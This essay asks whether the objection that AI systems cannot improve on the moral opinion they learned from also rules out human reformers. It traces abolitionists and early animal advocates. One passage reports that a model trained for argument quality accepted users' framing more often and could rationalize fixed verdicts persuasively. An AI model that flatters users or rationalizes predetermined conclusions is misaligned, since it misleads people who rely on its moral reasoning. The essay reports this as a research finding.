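# Does the circularity objection to moral insight in AI also rule out human moral reformers?

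## The objection and the reply, premise by premise

People now put moral questions to language models, which learn to predict text and are then usually trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Some critics raise the circularity objection, that such a system can only repeat the moral opinion it learned from, perhaps averaged or tidied up, and can never improve on it. The common answer, the parity reply, is that abolitionists and early advocates for animals also learned their morals from the cultures that raised them, yet came to reject part of what they had learned. If learning from existing opinion made improvement impossible, these reformers could not have improved on what they were taught, so the objection proves too much.

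The dispute about AI involves an older question about moral insight, which means coming to see, for good reasons and not by luck, that a prevailing moral view is mistaken. A reformer is a person who came to reject a moral view that was dominant in the society that raised them. The two sides disagree about whether a trained system could go through anything like what led the reformer to reject that view.

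### How a language model comes by its moral views

Training has two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, developers run a very large body of text through a neural network, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers to give a higher probability to the word that comes next. Nobody needs to label the text as right or wrong. But human writing is full of blame, praise, excuses and advice, so a network that predicts it well has to pick up regularities in who gets blamed for what. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which researchers could identify moral categories in a model's internal activity with a simple linear method, which suggests that moral abstractions can form "without explicit moral supervision". These abstractions may not be very solid, since the same review lists gaps between the principles a model endorses and its verdicts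 on cases, and justifications that shift with the apparent identity of the person asking.

Post-training, the later stages of training, shapes how the model behaves. In one standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and the model is trained to give more of the kind they preferred. Developers also train the model to follow written principles. *Cognifying Education* (2025) quotes one that favours the response with "more ethical and moral awareness", so long as it does not sound too condescending or condemnatory. Human opinion enters both before and during post-training. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *ProgressGym* that the text and the preference annotations both carry the biases and misconceptions of their time, and that a model may learn them.

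Delphi is a simpler case, and critics have studied it closely. The Allen Institute for AI released it in October 2021, and *Can machines learn morality?* (2021) introduced it as a system that had learned to predict people's ethical judgments about everyday situations. Its developers further trained an existing language model on 1.7 million such judgments from crowd workers. Delphi rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as okay, and killing a bear to please your child as bad. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır gave Delphi standard morality questionnaires to find out whose moral views its answers reflected. The answers ranked personal autonomy above community and religious purity, and care and fairness above loyalty and authority. This is roughly the profile of younger Americans, and so roughly that of the people who had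 supplied the labels.

### The argument and its two versions

In numbered form the circularity objection is short.

1. The system's moral outputs derive wholly from existing moral opinion.
2. What derives wholly from existing moral opinion cannot improve on it.
3. So the system cannot improve on existing moral opinion.

The third line follows from the first two, so the dispute is about the premises. For Delphi, premise 1 looks close to true, and the questionnaire results support it. For a current general-purpose model, the word "wholly" is harder to defend. Its training text contains a great deal that is not moral opinion (physiology, economic history, court records), and developers now also train models on mathematics and programming problems, where the reward depends on a checkable answer rather than anyone's approval. A critic can reply that none of this is *moral* input. That may be so,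 but plenty of human moral argument combines a familiar principle with an unfamiliar fact.

Line 3 can be read as either of two claims. On the capacity version, such a system cannot produce better moral views. On the justification version, we could have no good reason to accept the system's views as better, whatever it produces. The second claim can be true even if the first is false. For example, a random sentence generator might one day print a moral truth that nobody yet believes, but nobody would have any reason to take it seriously.

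The justification version has its own supporting argument, a dilemma. If the system agrees with prevailing opinion, it adds nothing, and if it disagrees, we can check it only against prevailing opinion, by which standard it is mistaken. Something like this already happens in testing. MORABLES, a benchmark built on fables, scores each answer against a single reference moral, so a model with a deeper reading of the fable would lose marks for it.

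*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) gives reason to doubt that we can avoid the dilemma by looking for signs of good moral thinking that do not depend on agreement with anyone, such as steadiness or quality of argument. The paper describes a model that was rewarded in training for the quality of its moral arguments. The model became readier to commit to verdicts and kept to them better under reordering, but it also accepted the user's framing more often, and its accuracy on MORABLES fell. The drop in accuracy should not carry too much weight, because MORABLES is the kind of test the dilemma puts in doubt. Even so, a model that keeps to its verdicts better under reordering but accepts the user's framing more often is not showing much insight by anybody's standard.

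### Who has pressed the worry, and how hard

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, gave the most exact statement of the objection, with Delphi as their target. The training data for such a system are pairs of a situation description *s* and an annotator's judgment *j* of that situation. Training usually minimises the sum of −log *p*(*j* | *s*) over all the pairs, where *p*(*j* | *s*) is the probability that the model gives to judgment *j* about situation *s*. The sum is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies of the annotators' judgments. Suppose 80 per cent of annotators call an act acceptable and 20 per cent call it wrong. The ideal model then gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.8, and a model that gave "wrong" a higher probability than 0.2 would score worse even if the 20 per cent were right.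 They therefore conclude that one cannot expect more than a system that can "mimic the specific population the data was collected from", as that population was at the time.

Talat and colleagues add an argument about averages, under the heading "Tyranny of the Mean". When visitors to a fair guess the weight of an ox, the mean of their guesses can be very close to the true weight. Talat and colleagues think it is a category error to treat morality the same way, because the ox has one weight that anyone can verify and a moral question has no such answer. The average moral judgment often just reflects the status quo. Their example is hostility to Roma people, which is the majority view in some parts of Europe and which a model could pick up from crowd judgments. There is some tension here, because if moral questions have no equivalent of the ox's weight, it is unclear what makes the majority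 wrong about the Roma. They answer only that they themselves believe such discrimination is unethical.

Talat and colleagues bring up the abolition of slavery themselves, which matters more for the parity reply. They credit abolition to disagreement and debate, and they hold that language models lack the agency needed to take part in a debate. So they already have an answer to anyone who cites human reformers.

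Kenward and Sinclair (2021), in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, are often grouped with proponents of the circularity objection, but they defend a different claim. They argue that people prefer machines whose moral verdicts match their own, so companies will build machines that reflect the status quo. People will then hand moral decisions over to those machines and hear less from human dissenters who might have changed their minds, and prevailing norms will "calcify". This is a prediction about how moral machines will affect society, and it sets no limit on what a machine could output. In fact, Kenward and Sinclair discuss engineers programming in more progressive values, and they object that the engineers would lack democratic legitimacy and that the public would resent being lectured.

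The philosopher Shannon Vallor raises this worry in the book *The AI Mirror* (2024). In a passage that Technology and Society's *Book Review* reproduces, Vallor describes AI tools as mirrors that point backwards, which become "straitjackets on our moral, intellectual, cultural and political imagination" when people use them as windows on the future. In a talk that New Humanist reported, Vallor said that "All an AI mirror can reflect is the past", because the past is all the data it has. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The AI Mirror* quotes a stronger line, about algorithms "mathematically guaranteed to reproduce the unsustainable patterns of the past". The guarantee holds for the narrow case that Talat and colleagues describe, a system that only matches the frequencies in its data, on questions like the ones in its data. It is much less clear what mathematics would guarantee about a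 model after several rounds of post-training, on a question that nobody in the data had asked.

Qiu and colleagues want AI systems to learn the mechanics of moral progress from historical text. They concede that any such method has difficulty accounting for how new moral concepts could emerge, "as opposed to mere quantitative amplification of existing moral concepts". A trend line from 1700 to 1800 can show a concern growing, but it is hard to see how it could show a concern that nobody has had yet. They raise this difficulty for data-driven methods, though, and suggest in the same paragraph that AI systems doing moral philosophy might overcome it.

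The statements from 2025 and 2026 are mostly more guarded. According to *Bounded Morality* (2026), human morality reflects the limits of human cognition, and "directly imitating human judgments risks reproducing those constraints". It proposes expanding the capacity for moral reasoning instead of copying verdicts. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) objects that any fixed choice of morality for a model "freezes a contingent moral snapshot as if it were universal". Yet the same paper says that models trained on the whole range of human writing learn that morality is plural, contested and inconsistent, which is far from a single snapshot. *The AI Ethical Resonance Hypothesis* (2025) leaves open whether AI can "transcend" data that are products of human culture. *token and taboo*, an undated LessWrong post, attributes the problem to post-training, in which developers make models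 "harmless" by the norms of the day. It argues that moral progress can depend on questioning taboos, which this training might discourage.

*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) takes the contrary view that if some moral judgments are true universally, an AI with a developed capacity for open reflection could converge on some of them. The existence of universally true moral judgments is a large assumption, and someone would also have to demonstrate this capacity in an AI.

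The numbered argument goes further than most published criticism. Talat and colleagues come close to claiming impossibility for one type of system, as does Vallor in the more sweeping passages. The other critics write about risks and tendencies.

### Proving too much

An argument proves too much if the same reasoning, applied to a different case, would establish something plainly false. The standard example is Anselm of Canterbury's eleventh-century argument for the existence of God. Anselm described God as a being so great that nothing greater can be thought of. He argued that even a fool who denies God understands this description, so such a being exists at least in the fool's thought. But if it existed only in thought, one could think of something greater, namely the same being existing in reality as well. That would contradict the description, so God exists.

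The monk Gaunilo answered Anselm's ontological argument with a parallel argument about an island. In the translation in LibreTexts' *Anselm's Ontological Argument and Gaunilo's Lost Island*, travellers tell of a lost island more excellent than all other lands. Gaunilo understands the description, so the island exists in his mind. It is more excellent to exist in reality too, and if the island did not, any real island would surpass it. Therefore the island exists. Gaunilo says that anyone who offered this proof would have to be joking, or else it would be hard to say who was the bigger fool, that person or Gaunilo himself if he accepted it.

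The island parallel shows that something is wrong with Anselm's argument, but not what. Mizrahi's *On Proving Too Much* distinguishes three things the charge might mean: that the argument has a false premise if it is valid, that it is invalid if its premises are true, or, more modestly, that its support is inconclusive because parallel support for an implausible conclusion undercuts it. All three depend on the parallel being a good one. Defenders of Anselm have long replied that it is not, since one can always add another palm tree to an island and so no island is the greatest thinkable. Critics can answer the parity reply in the same way, by challenging its parallel.

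### A reformer in the system's place

We can also apply the circularity objection to a person, such as someone who grew up in a slaveholding society and came to condemn slavery.

1. The reformer's moral views derive wholly from existing moral opinion.
2. What derives wholly from existing moral opinion cannot improve on it.
3. So the reformer cannot improve on existing moral opinion.

The conclusion looks false. Some people came to condemn slavery while most people around them accepted it, and nearly everyone now thinks they were right. Since the argument is valid, if its conclusion is false, at least one premise must be false too, which is the first of Mizrahi's readings.

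His charge of invalidity also has some force, because "derives wholly from" has two possible meanings. It may mean that existing opinion was the only moral teaching the reformer ever received. Premise 1 is then plausible for people and models alike, but premise 2 is not trivially true, since a pupil can work out things the teacher never taught. Or it may mean that the views contain nothing beyond what existing opinion already contains. Premise 2 is then nearly true by definition, but premise 1 assumes what the critic had to show. An argument that uses one meaning in premise 1 and the other in premise 2 is invalid, and I suspect that much of the objection's appeal comes from this shift in meaning.

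A critic who wants to keep the objection, or something like it, has four ways out.

One can **reject premise 2** by arguing that people can get more out of a body of opinion than any of its holders put in, for instance by applying an accepted principle to a case that everyone had exempted. The history of slavery gives this some support. The historian interviewed in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change* thinks it took no great moral insight to see that slavery was wrong, because just about every moral system had described it as in some way "against nature" and people had then built justifications around it. If so, people could correct existing opinion using ideas it already contained. But rejecting premise 2 means giving up the capacity version altogether. The remaining question is whether a given model can do this reasoning, which only evidence about models can settle.

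The critic can reply that human reformers had a source of insight besides opinion. They had feelings, saw suffering at first hand, listened to its victims and argued with their opponents. If any of that supplied something that opinion did not, premise 1 is false of the reformer and may still be true of the model. Talat and colleagues take this position, and identify agency and debate as what the model lacks. Anselm's defenders make the same kind of reply about the island. If the reply works, it saves the circularity objection, but the critic has a heavy burden of proof, having to show both that the extra source produced the insights of actual reformers and that a model cannot get the same benefit from the written testimony of people who had it.

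**One response is to deny that reformers improved on their culture.** An essay in The Philosopher attributes to the philosopher Jesse Prinz a position it calls anthropological antirealism, on which moral beliefs are just data points about a tribe. On this view, abolition was a change but not an improvement. This defeats the parity reply, but "the system cannot improve on existing opinion" then applies to everyone who has ever lived, so it is no longer an objection to AI in particular. People who doubt that there is moral truth also don't have to accept this position. *Bounded Morality* counts any better performance against a fixed moral objective as progress, without claiming that one morality is uniquely correct. Kenward and Sinclair offer only a sufficient condition, that values have improved if they change behaviour so as to make catastrophic, large-scale suffering substantially less likely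 without a matching rise in human rights violations.

**The critic can retreat from "cannot" to "is unlikely to".** A handful of reformers refutes a claim of impossibility but not a claim about likelihood. Their rarity may even help the critic, since most people who grew up in slaveholding societies did not become abolitionists. This is the safest of the four positions, and Kenward and Sinclair held it from the start. But nobody can defend it by argument alone, because how often a model departs from prevailing opinion for good reasons depends on its data, its post-training and the questions people ask it. The answer for Delphi may not hold for its successors.

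The justification version needs a separate test. A neighbour of an early abolitionist might have reasoned that the abolitionist's views conflicted with what decent people thought, that this was the only available standard, and that there could be no good reason to accept those views. Some such neighbours did change their minds, and it would be strange to call all of them irrational. The dilemma leaves out the fact that prevailing opinion consists of many beliefs. The neighbour also had beliefs about cruelty, families and what a person is, and could check the abolitionist's argument against them. A reader can check a model's argument in the same way, without first deciding whether to trust the model.

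The parallel is weaker when it comes to trust. The neighbour could see how the abolitionist lived and what the abolitionist gave up for the conviction, and could take that as some evidence of sincerity and judgment. In a model, the outward signs of these qualities are easier to produce. The training method in *Consistency Is Not Validity* taught its model to argue for any assigned ethical framework in the same confident tone, and the paper warns that the method could produce persuasive rationalizations for a verdict fixed in advance. So the justification version of the objection still gives some reason not to accept a moral view on a model's say-so, but much less reason to reject an argument one has checked for oneself.

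Even if the parity reply succeeds completely and premise 2 is false, that defeats the circularity objection without showing what any model can do. A parrot in Boston in 1850 also learned all its words from the people around it. If premise 2 is false, that upbringing alone did not rule out its becoming an abolitionist, but the parrot still could not reason about slavery. The Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* rates current systems as probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human, and that claim needs evidence of how the systems perform.

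## How abolitionists and early animal advocates came to their views

The parity reply depends on how reformers actually came to their views, which we can check in their own writings and in historians' work. A shopkeeper in Barbados and a student in Cambridge may have drawn on different sources besides received opinion.

The historian Christopher Leslie Brown told the 80,000 Hours Podcast that slavery was normal for most of recorded history. But people kept justifying it, and Brown takes such defences as a sign that somebody had questioned it. Aristotle argued that some people are slaves by nature. Some Stoics said that slavery held only the body and left the spirit free. A long tradition in Roman and medieval law treated slavery as a human convention contrary to natural law. In the sixteenth century, the friar Bartolomé de las Casas disputed the Spanish Crown's right to enslave the people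 it had conquered in the Americas. Enslaved people escaped and rebelled throughout.

Brown finds nobody before the eighteenth century who organised against slavery itself in all places. Earlier critics attacked particular practices in particular places. Still, a child in a slaveholding society inherited these older doubts as well as slavery itself.

### Gregory of Nyssa

Gregory, a fourth-century bishop of Nyssa, in what is now Turkey, condemned slavery in a sermon on Ecclesiastes. Opinion inside and outside the church overwhelmingly accepted slavery at the time, according to *Slavery as Foil* (Huffmaster, 2019). Hart (2009), in *The ‘Whole Humanity’*, knows of no other surviving ancient text that condemns slavery as fiercely or unequivocally.

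*A fuller extract from Gregory of Nyssa on the evils of slavery* (Pearse, 2019) reproduces the passage in English. Commenting on a verse in which King Solomon lists slaves among his possessions, Gregory asks what price Solomon paid for them. According to Genesis, God made human beings in his own image and gave them rule over the earth. Gregory reasons that a person's property is sold with the person, so the buyer of one human being would have to pay for the whole earth, which nobody can do. Genesis also limits human rule to fish, birds and beasts. Gregory adds that if worms ate the contract of sale, the owner would have nothing to show for the purchase. Owner and slave breathe the same air, have the same arrangement of guts and turn to the same dust.

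Breedlove and Fogleman (2024), in *Mirrors of Death, Images of God*, find three premises in this: human beings share one nature, that nature is free, and God has made them rulers of the creatures that lack reason. Gregory's congregation would have heard most of this before. The scholar Ilaria Ramelli, whom Breedlove and Fogleman quote, thinks Gregory owed much to Origen, a theologian of the previous century, and another scholar, Rachel Moriarty, finds a Stoic theme in his talk of common humanity. Members of his own family had apparently freed slaves when they took up an ascetic life. But the same teaching also left room for a different conclusion. His elder brother Basil, who had much the same education and the same scriptures, thought that subjection could be good for people unfit to govern themselves.

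Scholars disagree about how far Gregory meant to go. Huffmaster reads the sermon as theology and denies that it is an abolitionist tract. Moriarty and Lionel Wickham think its main target is the owner's pride, more than the injury to the slave, though Breedlove and Fogleman reply that this plays down what Gregory says about freedom. Pearse points out that Gregory never asks for slavery to end. This matters less for the question of moral insight than it might seem, because a person can see that a practice is wrong without campaigning against it, and Gregory does tell owners that they have no title to what they think they own. His argument is limited in another way, because it relies on a contrast between human beings and animals, and one of its steps is "Irrational beasts are the only slaves of mankind."

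### The Germantown petition and the Quakers

Thirteen centuries later, in 1688, four men in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed what Bryn Mawr College's *Germantown Protest, 1688* calls the first organised protest against slavery in the Americas. They were Quakers, members of the Society of Friends, a Protestant movement that began in England in the mid-seventeenth century. Empire and American Religion's *Germantown Protest* (2026), which prints their text, explains that they spoke for a community of Dutch and German immigrants, many of them former Mennonites, who had come for religious freedom and were disturbed to find English Quakers holding Africans as slaves.

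The signers' main argument is the Golden Rule, that we should treat others as we want to be treated, and they allow no exception for "generation, descent, or color". They remind their readers how frightened people are at sea when a strange ship appears, fearing that it is Turkish and that its crew will sell them into slavery. They also argue from other beliefs Quakers already held. Stealing is unlawful, and many of these captives are stolen, so Quakers should not buy them. Owners who sell a wife away from her husband and give her to another man are causing adultery. Pennsylvania offers liberty of conscience and should offer liberty of the body too, except to evildoers. The signers ask whether slaves who rose up would not have as much right to fight for their freedom as their masters have to keep them enslaved. They end by asking anyone who thinks Christians may do this to explain why. The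 local meeting passed the petition up to the Yearly Meeting in Philadelphia, which declined to comment.

Almost none of the petition's principles would have been new to its readers. But the signers only partly fit the definition of a reformer. They had grown up in Europe, where, they report, people were horrified to hear of Quakers handling human beings like cattle. They came to Pennsylvanian slavery as newcomers, so they had less to unlearn than someone raised in a slaveholding household.

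Quakers appear often in the early history of abolition, even though they owned and traded slaves while they debated slavery in the 1680s and 1690s. Brown's explanation starts with their form of worship. They had no priesthood and anyone could speak, so a majority could not easily silence a dissenter by declaring the view unorthodox. Slavery also conflicted with their pacifism, because it required violence, and with the simplicity and humility they preached, because it brought them wealth and power over others.

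Location and the local economy mattered as well. In Pennsylvania and the neighbouring colonies, slaves never made up more than about a fifth of the population, and usually 5 or 10 per cent, and poorer white people did the same kinds of work. Quakers there saw slavery all the time, but their whole way of life didn't depend on it. Barbados, England's first major sugar colony, also had many Quakers in the late seventeenth century. Some of them objected to slaveholding, but opponents soon silenced them and no movement developed. Brown insists that no single factor is enough.

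Quaker opinion on slavery shifted over about three generations. *Anthony Benezet, Antislavery Rhetoric and the Age of Sensibility* (Carey, 2016) traces Quaker discussion of slavery back to the 1670s and estimates that by the 1740s more Quakers opposed it than supported it, at least in public. According to Brown, many Quakers at this time also feared that they had grown less devout than their grandparents, and giving up slaves became one way to show what it meant to be a Quaker. At first they were setting rules for their own membership and did not plan to change the law for anyone else.

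### Lay, Woolman and Benezet

Three Quakers who took part in that shift arrived at their views by different routes. Benjamin Lay, a third-generation English Quaker, kept a shop in Barbados with his wife Sarah. In *All Slave-Keepers That keep the Innocent in Bondage, Apostates*, which Benjamin Franklin printed twenty years later, Lay dates his conviction against slavery to 1718, when he was living there. He recalls that hundreds of starving people came to the shop on Sundays. The couple handed out rotten cheese, decayed fish and biscuits that cockroaches had bitten, and when they threw spoiled food into the street, people tore at one another to get it. He remembers best the faces of those who got nothing. Smithsonian magazine's *The “Quaker Comet” Was the Greatest Abolitionist You’ve Never Heard Of* (2017) adds that he saw a man kill himself to escape another whipping.

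Lay had also learned about slavery outside Barbados. As a young sailor he had heard shipmates describe how slave ships filled their holds. He had also spent nearly eighteen months on a voyage with four men who had been slaves in Turkey for seventeen years, and he judged from their stories that the Turks had treated them less cruelly than Christians treated Africans. The Germantown signers had asked their readers to imagine Turkish slavery, but Lay could compare the two from what he had seen and heard. He also appealed to the Golden Rule, and he accused Quakers of hypocrisy for refusing to bear arms while buying captives whom others had taken in war. He knew of earlier opponents of slavery too. His book opens with a 1718 essay by William Burling of Long Island, who says that God showed him the evil of slavery before he was twelve. In Philadelphia Lay befriended Ralph Sandiford, who had published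 his own attack on slavery against the wishes of the Quaker authorities.

Many other people, including Quakers, saw the same hunger in Barbados and went on as before. Lay thought that nobody who stays involved in slavery can see how evil it is, because long custom has made it "so familiar, easy and sweet". His theory is plausible and fits Brown's point about Pennsylvania, but it doesn't explain why Lay saw the evil when other shopkeepers did not.

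Lay's explanation was religious. Quakers believed in an Inward Light, something of God in every person that can show them directly what is right, and Lay thought that this Truth had led him. If he was right, he had a source of insight that did not depend on opinion. But he complains in the same book that the slaveholding ministers claimed to have received the same revelation. When both sides appeal to the Light, they need some other way to settle who has understood it, and in practice Lay argued from scripture and from his opponents' own principles, but did not persuade them. In 1738 he ran a sword through a hollow book at the Yearly Meeting, spattering slaveholders with red juice from a bladder inside it, and the Quakers disowned him that year.

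John Woolman changed when he first had to take part in slavery, which until then he had only seen other people practice. He learned no new fact about it at that moment. He had grown up among Quakers in New Jersey, where slaves were a familiar sight, and was working as a clerk in a shop. *An Abstract of The Journal of John Woolman* dates the event to 1742, when his employer told him to write a bill of sale for a Black woman. He wrote it, but felt so uneasy that he told his employer and the buyer, an elderly Quaker, that he thought slave-keeping inconsistent with Christianity. When another man later asked him for a similar document, he refused.

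Woolman spent the next thirty years travelling among Quaker slaveholders and reasoning with them. In one argument he granted their best case, supposing for the sake of argument that some captives had committed crimes that made them unfit for liberty. A just buyer would still need full knowledge of the crimes and of anything that excused them, which was very hard to get. Even if a buyer had that knowledge, Woolman says, "the innocent children ought not to be made slaves, because their parents sinned". No slaveholder in his audience would have wanted to deny that principle about punishment, and it was enough to rule out hereditary slavery.

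In his journal, Woolman traces his conscience to an earlier event. As a boy, he threw stones at a robin guarding her nest and killed her. He was pleased for a few minutes, then horrified. He killed the chicks as well, so they would not starve. He concluded that God has put into the human mind a principle that "incites to exercise goodness towards every living creature", and that a person who keeps ignoring it becomes callous. Elsewhere he writes that this principle has had different names in different ages and is "confined to no forms of religion". So Woolman thought that everyone had this principle, not just him, but that most people had stopped listening to it.

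Anthony Benezet was a schoolteacher. His Protestant family fled France for London when he was two, then moved to Philadelphia when he was seventeen and joined the Quakers. From 1750 he taught enslaved children at his home in the evenings, and he concluded that their talents varied just as white children's did, which removed one common excuse for slavery. In eight publications he gathered evidence about the trade, mostly from travellers, naturalists and the slave traders themselves, because nobody could accuse such witnesses of prejudice against it.

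Roberts Vaux, who published a biography of Benezet in 1817, says that Benezet's sympathy for the enslaved came before his research. That may be right, but Carey shows that writers of the period liked to present good men as moved by feeling, as Vaux does when he describes Benezet fainting at the sight of blood.

By the time Benezet began to write against slavery, most Quakers who spoke publicly on it agreed with him. Brown credits him with taking their case to everyone else. When American colonists began to claim natural rights against the British Parliament, Benezet and his allies asked about the natural rights of slaves. The idea of natural rights had been available for centuries, but European thinkers had not extended it to enslaved Africans. If all people have a right to liberty, it follows that enslaved people do too, yet many colonists did not notice the inconsistency until the dispute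 with Parliament drew their attention to it.

### Cugoano and Equiano

Unlike these writers, Ottobah Cugoano had been enslaved himself. He grew up on the coast of present-day Ghana, where kidnappers seized him when he was about thirteen. He worked as a slave in Grenada, came to England in 1772 and gained his freedom. His *Thoughts and Sentiments on the Evil and Wicked Traffic of the Slavery and Commerce of the Human Species* (1787) demanded an end to slavery, when most British campaigners were asking only for an end to the trade. He argued from the Bible and from natural liberty, and he held that the enslaved had a right to resist and that the whole British nation shared the guilt. He acknowledged that Africans had kidnapped him and that people in his country kept slaves, though he thought they treated their slaves far better than slaveholders in the West Indies did.

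Olaudah Equiano published his *Interesting Narrative* two years later. In it he says that he grew up in what is now Nigeria, in a family that owned slaves, until kidnappers took him at about the age of eleven. A baptismal record and a naval one put his birth in South Carolina, and historians still argue about where he was born. Nobody disputes his years as a slave at sea and in the West Indies, or that he bought his freedom in 1766. An encyclopedia entry, *Woolman, John*, reproduces Equiano's description of a sale in which, at a signal, "the buyers rush at once into the yard" to grab the people they want, and the noise and the buyers' eager faces add to the captives' terror. Equiano also referred readers to Benezet for parts of his description of Africa, so even his testimony drew partly on reading.

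In the *Narrative*, Equiano describes how, ten years after buying his freedom, he helped choose slaves for a plantation on the coast of Central America and then supervised them. He says he treated them well. Brown recounts a starker case, in which other traders captured some West African princes who were slave traders themselves and shipped them to the Americas. The princes eventually got home by way of England and went straight back to trading slaves. They seem to have objected only to the enslavement of people like themselves.

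Enslaved people evidently learned from experience that slavery was terrible to undergo, but that experience did not always teach them that nobody should undergo it. Cugoano and Equiano did make that general claim, largely in Christian terms they had learned as captives or free men in the British world. Whether testimony like theirs gives readers knowledge they could not get in any other way is a separate question.

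### Clarkson's prize essay

Thomas Clarkson had no such experience, and his case is the closest in this history to learning from text alone. He was a clergyman's son who was preparing for the church. In 1785 Peter Peckard, the vice-chancellor of Cambridge, set a question for the university's Latin essay prize that asked whether it is right to make slaves of others against their will. Clarkson had won a Latin prize the year before and felt he would lose face if he did not win again. In his 1808 history of the abolition campaign, he says that he was "wholly ignorant of this subject", had only a few weeks, and looked forward to the pleasure of inventing arguments.

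According to the same history, Clarkson got access to the papers of a dead friend who had been in the slave trade, and he talked to several officers who had served in the West Indies. Neither source gave him enough. Then he happened to pick up a newspaper at a friend's house and saw an advertisement for Benezet's book on Guinea. He hurried to London to buy it, found almost everything he wanted in it, and went on to the authors Benezet had used.

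Clarkson's reasons for believing these authors show careful thought about evidence and have little to do with morality. The authors had lived in Africa or visited it often, so they knew their subject firsthand. Some had been in the trade and were unlikely to make themselves look worse than they had to. They wrote before anyone was thinking of abolition, so they could not have slanted their accounts for or against it. They were also dead by then, so nobody could pressure them.

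The reading ruined Clarkson's pleasure in the contest. Carey quotes his recollection that he was uneasy all day and sometimes "never closed [his] eye-lids for grief". He kept a candle burning so he could get up and write down any thoughts that might be useful. He won the prize and read the essay aloud in Cambridge. On the ride back to London he kept getting off his horse to walk, and tried to persuade himself that what he had written could not be true. But the more he thought about his sources, the more he believed them. Near Wades Mill in Hertfordshire he sat down by the road and thought that, if the essay was true, it was time somebody put an end to the calamities it described.

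Carey describes this change as mainly emotional, and Clarkson certainly grieved. But the question he says he kept asking himself in the woods that autumn was a factual one, "Are these things true?" He seems never to have doubted that, if they were true, they were wrong. For a while his distress gave him a motive to disbelieve the evidence, but his reasoning about the witnesses prevented him. It is hard to say whether feeling or reasoning convinced him.

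Besides books, he had the dead man's papers and the officers' conversation, which were also second-hand reports. His account of writing the essay mentions no visit to a plantation or a slave ship and no conversation with anyone who had been a slave. He boarded ships and questioned sailors later, when he was already convinced and was collecting evidence to convince Parliament. He also had a Christian education and the ordinary capacity to be upset by other people's pain.

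Clarkson also had much help from earlier dissenters. He knew that Peckard had denounced the slave trade in a university sermon in 1784, which was partly why he took the question to be about the African trade. Many of the authorities he read had accepted or practised that trade, but Benezet had chosen and arranged them to condemn it. Clarkson's case therefore doesn't show whether someone could reach an anti-slavery conclusion from purely pro-slavery writing. He went from not having thought about slavery to being sure it was wrong, and he does not describe himself as having once defended it.

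Clarkson's roadside story also calls for caution because he wrote it down more than twenty years later, when he was a celebrated campaigner who saw Providence in lucky meetings, and people tend to embellish such scenes when they retell them. His debt to Benezet is easier to believe, because acknowledging it gives Benezet some of the credit. Carey, in *Anthony Benezet (1713-1784)*, agrees that Benezet's works were instrumental in starting Clarkson's career.

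Clarkson at first thought that hardly anyone else cared. In March 1786 he visited William Dillwyn, a Quaker near London, and was astonished to learn that Dillwyn and five others had already formed a committee, that a society existed in America, and that two men in England, Granville Sharp and James Ramsay, had been at work for years. In his history, Clarkson emphasises how independently these people had begun. Sharp came to the subject through the case of Jonathan Strong, and Ramsay had spent nineteen years on St Christopher. They were not completely independent, though, since Dillwyn had been Benezet's pupil and had copied out his manuscripts.

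The decision to act was a separate step. At a dinner in Kent later that year, Clarkson exclaimed that he was ready to devote himself to the cause. He woke the next morning worried about what he had said, went for a walk in the woods, and considered in turn whether he knew enough, who would support him, where the money would come from, and whether anybody else had the time. Others had held the moral view before him, but Brown, who set out to avoid writing a history of heroes, came to regard Clarkson as essential because he was the first to think that there should be a national public movement against the trade. Looking back on the campaign, in a passage in Liberty Fund's *Thomas Clarkson on the “glorious” victory*, Clarkson called it a contest "not of brutal violence, but of reason", and in the next sentence described his own side as those who "felt deeply".

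### Early advocates for animals

The dispute about animals was less about facts. Few people who worked with horses doubted that a whip hurt them, but most doubted that the pain mattered much. Some philosophers did follow René Descartes in treating animals as a kind of machine. People who objected to cruelty usually did so because of its effect on the cruel person. John Locke, for instance, advised parents in 1693 to stop children tormenting small creatures because the habit would harden the children towards people. Cockfighting and bull-baiting were ordinary entertainment. When the clergyman James Granger preached against the abuse of animals in 1772, he reported that his hearers thought mentioning dogs and horses degraded the pulpit, and took it as a sign that he was going mad.

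Thomas Tryon had gone much further a century earlier. He was a shepherd as a boy and then an apprentice hatter in London, where he read the German mystic Jakob Böhme. In 1657, by his own account, an inner voice told him to give up meat. He later worked for some years in Barbados, and in 1684 he published *Friendly Advice to the Gentlemen-Planters of the East and West Indies*, which includes a long complaint in the voice of a slave and a dialogue in which a slave out-argues his Christian master. He also wrote a complaint in the voice of the birds. His advice to the planters was more about milder treatment than release, so he dissented less thoroughly on slavery than Lay did. He gave up meat before he went to Barbados, and he seems to have extended to slaves the idea that cruelty violates something divine in the creature that suffers it.

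Lay knew Tryon's work, and a portrait from the 1750s shows him holding one of Tryon's books. He ate no meat because he believed that God was present in all living things, and according to Pittwire he spun flax for his clothes to avoid using wool. He refused sugar and tobacco because slaves had produced them. Lay and Tryon were not quite alone in dissenting on both slavery and animals. Vaux says that Benezet gave up meat in his last years, and William Wilberforce, who led the fight against the slave trade in Parliament, helped to found the Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals in 1824. A habit of asking who else feels pain may lead from one cause to the other, though it need not, as Gregory's sermon shows.

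Humphry Primatt, an Anglican clergyman, connected racial slavery to cruelty to animals in *A Dissertation on the Duty of Mercy and Sin of Cruelty to Brute Animals* (1776). He argued that God made some people white and others black, and that there is no merit in either colour, so a white man has no right to tyrannise over a black man. Nor does a tall or clever man have a right to abuse a short or foolish one. An animal's shape is also God's choice and not the animal's fault, so it gives nobody a right to torment the animal. Primatt wrote, "Pain is pain, whether it be inflicted on man or on beast." He added that an animal has no afterlife in which God could make up for its suffering, which makes cruelty to it worse in one respect. He did not object to killing animals for food if it was done quickly. He wrote eleven years before the British abolition campaign began, and he evidently expected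 some readers to accept his premise that racial slavery was wrong.

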